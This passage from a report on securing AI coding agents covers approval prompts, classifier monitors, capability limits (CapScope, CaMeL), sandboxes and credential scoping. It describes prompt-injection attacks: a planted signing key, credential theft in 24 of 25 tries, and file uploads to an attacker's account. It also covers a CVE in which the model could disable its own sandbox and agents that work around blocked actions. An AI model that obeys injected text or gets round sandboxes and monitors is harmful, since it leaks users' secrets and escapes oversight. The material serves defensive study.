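The approval prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do. In the survey, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. This is consistent with the idea that people review better when they have something concrete to check, though the survey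 can't show cause.

### Testers against the classifier

Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

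The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, the testers would have blocked only six commands beyond the classifier's 937, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so this kind of human review would have been a poor backup.

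Testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic's account doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command.

The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful. They had no code, passwords or customers of their own at risk, and they were paid to finish a session. A developer who sees a command aimed at the company's live database has a much stronger reason to stop. Knowing that someone was watching may have made the testers more careful, but evidently not by much.

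The commands also suited the classifier because they were clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the tester's task. The classifier's main difficulty is deciding how far a user's consent extends. Developers know what they meant by a vague request, so they might do better on such cases. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false positives.

The study is therefore good evidence that routinely clicking to approve commands is weak protection, and that a classifier catches far more obvious dangers than an inattentive person does. The exact figures shouldn't be applied to a developer who reviews a few important commands in a familiar project.

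Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These developers were doing real work, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in tasks or experience. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the systems may not flag sessions in the two modes equally often.

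### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information. For instance, before the agent sends anything to a code repository, the classifier now receives information about whether the repository is public. It also receives information about whether a command would discard unsaved work.

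Apollo then tested the new version of the classifier, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the unseen set is better evidence that the improvement generalizes, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The 7% figure also does not cover adaptive attacks, because Apollo retested with a prepared set.

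### What a classifier cannot settle

More information helped because a command's effects often depend on more than its text. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that the command uses. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks to measure this problem. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but the command did damage in only one of them.

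The researchers ran auto mode's harness with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers then replaced the classifier with their system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and the share of harmless tasks in which the system blocked the command fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

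Without the report from the isolated run, Caper's approving model was more cautious but did not achieve the same result. When Wu and colleagues gave it the full conversation but no report, it blocked the harmless command in 61.8% of pairs. With the report, it blocked the harmless command in 1.0%. The isolated run adds about half a second to each allowed command. It can't undo effects that leave the machine, so Caper has to keep the network disconnected or simulated. The researchers haven't tested Caper against an attacker who adapts to it.

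Even with good evidence, a language model still makes the decision, and it may misread a request or share a blind spot with the agent it supervises. It also approves one action at a time, and several actions that each look reasonable can add up to a result the user would never have approved. OpenAI found in its own testing that its reviewer could be misled, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this class of system to provide firm guarantees. Trajectory Labs had no successful attacks against auto mode, but Rehberger later did, which shows how much the outcome depends on the attack.

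Anthropic states that auto mode "relies on classification systems and therefore does not eliminate risk". That warning now applies to more users because, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Rules that forbid a tool outright apply in every mode, whatever the classifier decides.

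## Restricting what a hijacked agent can do

Training and screening make a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out. A more cautious approach is to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to limit what the agent can do when that happens. Ordinary code has to enforce these limits, and the model must have no way to change them. For example, injected text can't make an agent leak the contents of a file it has no way to open.

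Many coding agents start with far more access than they need, and they can often read or change a file just by naming it. Security engineers call this ambient authority.

### Permissions set before the agent reads the repository

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system that replaces ambient authority with explicit permissions. CapScope is built on Pi, an open-source coding agent.

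CapScope sets the permissions before the agent reads any repository text. A separate language model call predicts which permissions the task will need, using only the developer's request and the project's file names. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into an upper limit on permissions for the whole session. The harness stores this limit outside the context, so nothing the agent reads later can raise it.

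Each permission, or capability, is a pair (*e*, φ). The first part is a kind of effect: reading a file, writing a file or running a command. The second is a test of the details. A capability covers a tool call with tool *t* and arguments *a* if

eff(*t*) = *e* and φ(*a*) is true

where eff(*t*) is the kind of effect the tool has. For a file, the test is whether the path lies inside an allowed folder once the harness has resolved any symbolic links. For a command, the harness splits compound commands and compares each part's program and arguments with an approved list. It runs the call only if the agent making it holds a capability that covers it. Whether the text behind the call was hostile makes no difference.

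When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent gets its own, narrower set of capabilities:

C″ = { *c*′ ∈ C′ : *c*′ ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ D }

Here C′ is the set requested for the second agent, D is the ceiling, and *c*′ ⪯ *c* means that *c*′ has the same kind of effect as *c* and no broader scope. The harness drops any request that exceeds the ceiling.

In the paper's main example, a developer asks the agents to fix a login module that is failing its tests. The ceiling allows the agents to read the project, edit its source code and run the tests. An orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, lets a runner read and run the tests and a patcher edit the source. An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking message that a signing key has changed, with a new key to put in the source code. Anyone who knows that key could forge logins.

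CapScope blocks this attack because the runner, which read the message, can't write to source files. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't stop it, because the attack is an ordinary edit to an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task would also allow it, since the repair requires source edits.

### CapScope's 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested five small Python repairs. They hid instructions in five places: the README, the AGENTS.md instruction file, a skill, a source comment and the test output. The instructions were to take plausible actions that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. The researchers ran every combination of repair and hiding place three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 300 runs.

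| Condition | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The shared policy also came from the trusted request and the project's structure, so giving each agent separate permissions probably accounts for most of the further drop from 33 to 3. CapScope blocked the injected action without making the model harder to fool. The model still attempted the action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness let it through in only three.

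All three attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can still succeed if a permission is broader than the subtask needs, or if injected text influences the orchestrator when it describes a subtask and requests permissions for it.

Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs resulted from a ceiling that was too low. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit but the system never passed it to the patcher. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time. Agents often retried actions that the harness had blocked, which helps explain why the mean time more than doubled. The researchers had turned off human approval, so nobody could grant a missing permission or stop the retries.

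The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3.5-flash, and five simple bugs. The tests also left out a possible attack on the initial prediction, which depends on file names that an attacker may be able to choose.

CapScope also can't control what an approved command does once it starts. Running the tests executes the repository's own code, which can do anything the operating system permits. CapScope therefore needs a sandbox beneath it.

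### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, sets the agent's possible steps before it reads any untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no access to privileged tools. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program and makes the tool calls.

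Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a test for the date reported in issue 12 and then run the tests. The planner might write:

```
issue = read_issue(12)
day = ask_quarantined_model("Which date fails?", issue, type=Date)
add_test_case("tests/test_dates.py", day)
run_tests()
```

The issue also contains a hidden instruction to send the project's configuration to an outside address. The planner never receives this instruction, and the program has no step that sends anything. The attacker can still influence the value of `day`, but the program accepts only a date, so the worst result is a test for the wrong date.

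A false value can do more harm if it is a file path, web address or piece of code. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). For example, a policy could stop the program from copying a private configuration value into a public comment.

How much protection this gives depends on the policy. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defense, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone and 23.1% with its normal policies. A strict mode reduced the rate to zero by also tracking indirect influence, such as when untrusted data determines which branch of the program runs. But complete policies are much harder to write for real systems, according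 to the study.

Delegating work between agents can also undo the separation. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents with CaMeL and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent pasted a summary of the data into its request to another agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

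Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In its developers' tests on office tasks, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

### What a fixed plan costs

According to *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), the original CaMeL study reported that CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by several points and used 2.8 times as many tokens. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger drop on 112 tasks involving industrial equipment. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for those two.

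Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to write its program before seeing any results. Unlike an ordinary agent, which can add a step when it learns something unexpected, a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that operate a screen. Its solution was to give the planner tools for checking conditions, so that one program could cover more situations.

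None of these tests involved programming, where the problem may be worse. When an agent investigates an unknown bug, each error message helps determine which file to open next, and a planner can't list every possibility in advance. The planner could leave those choices to the quarantined model, but that model would then write code after reading the hostile text. An injection couldn't add a step that sends files elsewhere, but it could still put a flaw in the patch. CaMeL is therefore better suited to routine jobs with predictable steps, such as updating a version number, than to open-ended debugging.

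### Sandboxes, network limits and short-lived credentials

A sandbox limits every program the agent starts, including tests and installation scripts, regardless of what the agent plans to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Code's sandbox, which lets programs read files but write only inside the workspace, and blocks network access by default.

An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why such limits matter. A researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

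The instruction arrived in the user's message, so role confusion wasn't involved, and training a model to identify sources correctly would not have helped. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files the agent could read could have stopped the theft. A sandbox that allows the agent to read every file would have to rely on the network limit.

Agents often need some network access, so operators commonly allow a list of approved domains. This is risky because allowing a domain usually allows everything its service can do. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that has to reach Anthropic's servers. Outside researchers reported an attack in which a file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions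 and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a related design in which a relay adds the model provider's key to each request, so the agent never holds the key. By default, the relay forwards only requests to run the model, which blocks access to the provider's file storage and web search.

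Short-lived credentials limit how much an attacker gains from a stolen key. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a session token with fewer permissions. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own credentials.

The same approach can apply to write access. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent spends six minutes reading code to diagnose a failed build, then requests write access for the six minutes it needs to make the repair. An agent that requested read and write access at the start would hold write access for 20 minutes. These times are illustrative, not measured. An injection that takes effect while the agent has write access could still use it.

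Operators also need to test that the limits are in force. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, reports that all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the network could reach the internet, because the software that created them had never installed the block. Anthropic also found that its own network filter failed, while widely used isolation software held up well.

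### What the limits leave open

The controls address different harms, so operators usually need several.

| Control | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Writes only inside the workspace | Changes to system files, login keys and other projects | Damage to the project itself |
| No network access | Sending secrets out and downloading the attacker's code | Damage that needs no connection |
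| Approved domains only | Direct contact with the attacker's server | Misuse of an approved service |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Later use of a stolen key and access unrelated to the task | Misuse while the credential is valid |
| Separate permissions for each agent | Actions outside an agent's permissions | Misuse of permissions it does have |
| A plan fixed in advance | Steps the attacker tries to add | False data in the planned steps |

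Bad code is hard to contain because the agent's job is to produce code that will leave the sandbox. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent can read the developer's repository but edits only its own copy. Its work leaves the sandbox when a person fetches the agent's branch. This lets the developer inspect the changes, but they may still miss a hidden flaw.

If the developer merges code containing the attacker's signing key from the CapScope example, the company's servers may later run that code without the sandbox's limits. Code review and tests have to catch the key before that happens. If an automated pipeline merged and deployed the agent's changes, no human would check them first.

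An injection can also outlast the session where it began. Anthropic warns that hostile text saved in an agent's memory or instruction files returns to the context each time the agent starts. Deleting the sandbox afterward doesn't remove the injection if these files survive.

### When the model can turn off the sandbox

OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent, let the model turn off the operating system sandbox that restricted its commands. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), the model could do this by setting a parameter in any call to the shell tool, and the default configuration allowed commands to run without the sandbox. An attacker who hijacked the model could therefore run any command on the developer's machine.

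INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, in its June 2, 2026 entry *CVE-2026-42074*. OpenClaude fixed it in version 0.5.1.

Even a sound sandbox could have failed here, because the harness let the language model decide when to use it, although the project's own threat model classed the language model as untrusted. Like GhostApproval, this is a flaw in the harness. Some commands do need to run outside a sandbox, but permission should come from the user or an administrator through a setting the model can't change.

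Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox, though the route is less direct. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command needs to run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a careless human approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. In Claude Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, but the code that the agent runs stays inside.

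Filters that read a command's text can misjudge what the shell will run. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026) found that this or a related weakness left ten of eleven open-source agents exposed. Operating system limits avoid the problem because they apply to what a program tries to do, however the command is written.

### Whether strict limits stop useful work

Developers may reasonably object that an agent without network access or write permission can't do much of their work. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured this effect by turning the built-in controls of six coding agents on and off. All six ran on the same model, GLM-5.2. The percentages below are shares of automatic checks. Some checks tested whether an attack had taken effect, and others tested whether the legitimate work was correct.

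| Control | Attack effects, off / on | Legitimate work, off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% / 0.8% | 90.9% / 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% / 0.8% | 69.8% / 35.8% |
| Approved commands only | 98.1% / 50.0% | 99.2% / 97.7% |
| Forbidden commands | 41.7% / 1.3% | 94.6% / 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% / 46.9% | 81.6% / 81.9% |

Each control had its own set of tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the controls. But the effect on legitimate work varied widely. Read-only mode cut successful work by about half, while the limits on commands and file paths reduced it little or not at all. The list of forbidden commands even improved the results, partly because some attacks would have spoiled the agent's legitimate output.

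Network isolation caused 162 additional checks to fail, 161 of them for work that needed a connection. In one task, the agent had to install a package from a registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Cutting off the network blocked both the installation and the theft. A rule that allowed connections only to the registry might have let the installation finish while still blocking the theft.

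The average for file paths combines very different results from different products. In Codex, the limit reduced attack effects from 100% to zero, but in Claude Code they stayed at 97.5%, so an operator can't tell from a setting's name how much protection it gives.

Davidovich and colleagues tested how several limits, applied together, affect coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, the agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could reach only approved domains, including 205 from a standard list for developers. Every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

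Seven of the tasks were impossible under these rules. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the network and file limits added only 1.8 percentage points to the drop.

The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's published solution still worked under the strict policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate fell by only two points. On the 32 tasks where the researchers had to rewrite it, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before giving jobs to an agent, a company could rerun known solutions under a proposed policy to see which jobs the policy would disrupt.

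These figures may overstate the overhead for an agent that knows the limits in advance. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so the agents found them by running into errors. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all the overhead came from attempts to work around blocked actions, such as building tools from source code. The study didn't measure how many attacks its policies would have stopped.

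Limits can save work too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it.

Another way to reduce the drawbacks of restrictions is to judge each operation in the context of the task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) does this for system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It pauses these calls before they take effect. Fixed rules decide the routine cases, and a language model judges whether the rest are safe and necessary for the task.

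In 340 test attacks, AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.9% of its programming tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% unsupervised. A defense based only on fixed rules lowered the share of tasks solved to 63.5%, mainly because one rule blocked all use of Python. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and less than half a cent per task.

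This flexibility makes security depend partly on a model's judgement again. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% and 15.3% of cases when the task description included a false reason for the harmful step, but in 7.1% when the harmful code was hidden in a tool or the repository. Fixed limits should therefore cover whatever the agent must never do. For example, if credentials are never in the sandbox, a wrong decision by the model can't expose them.
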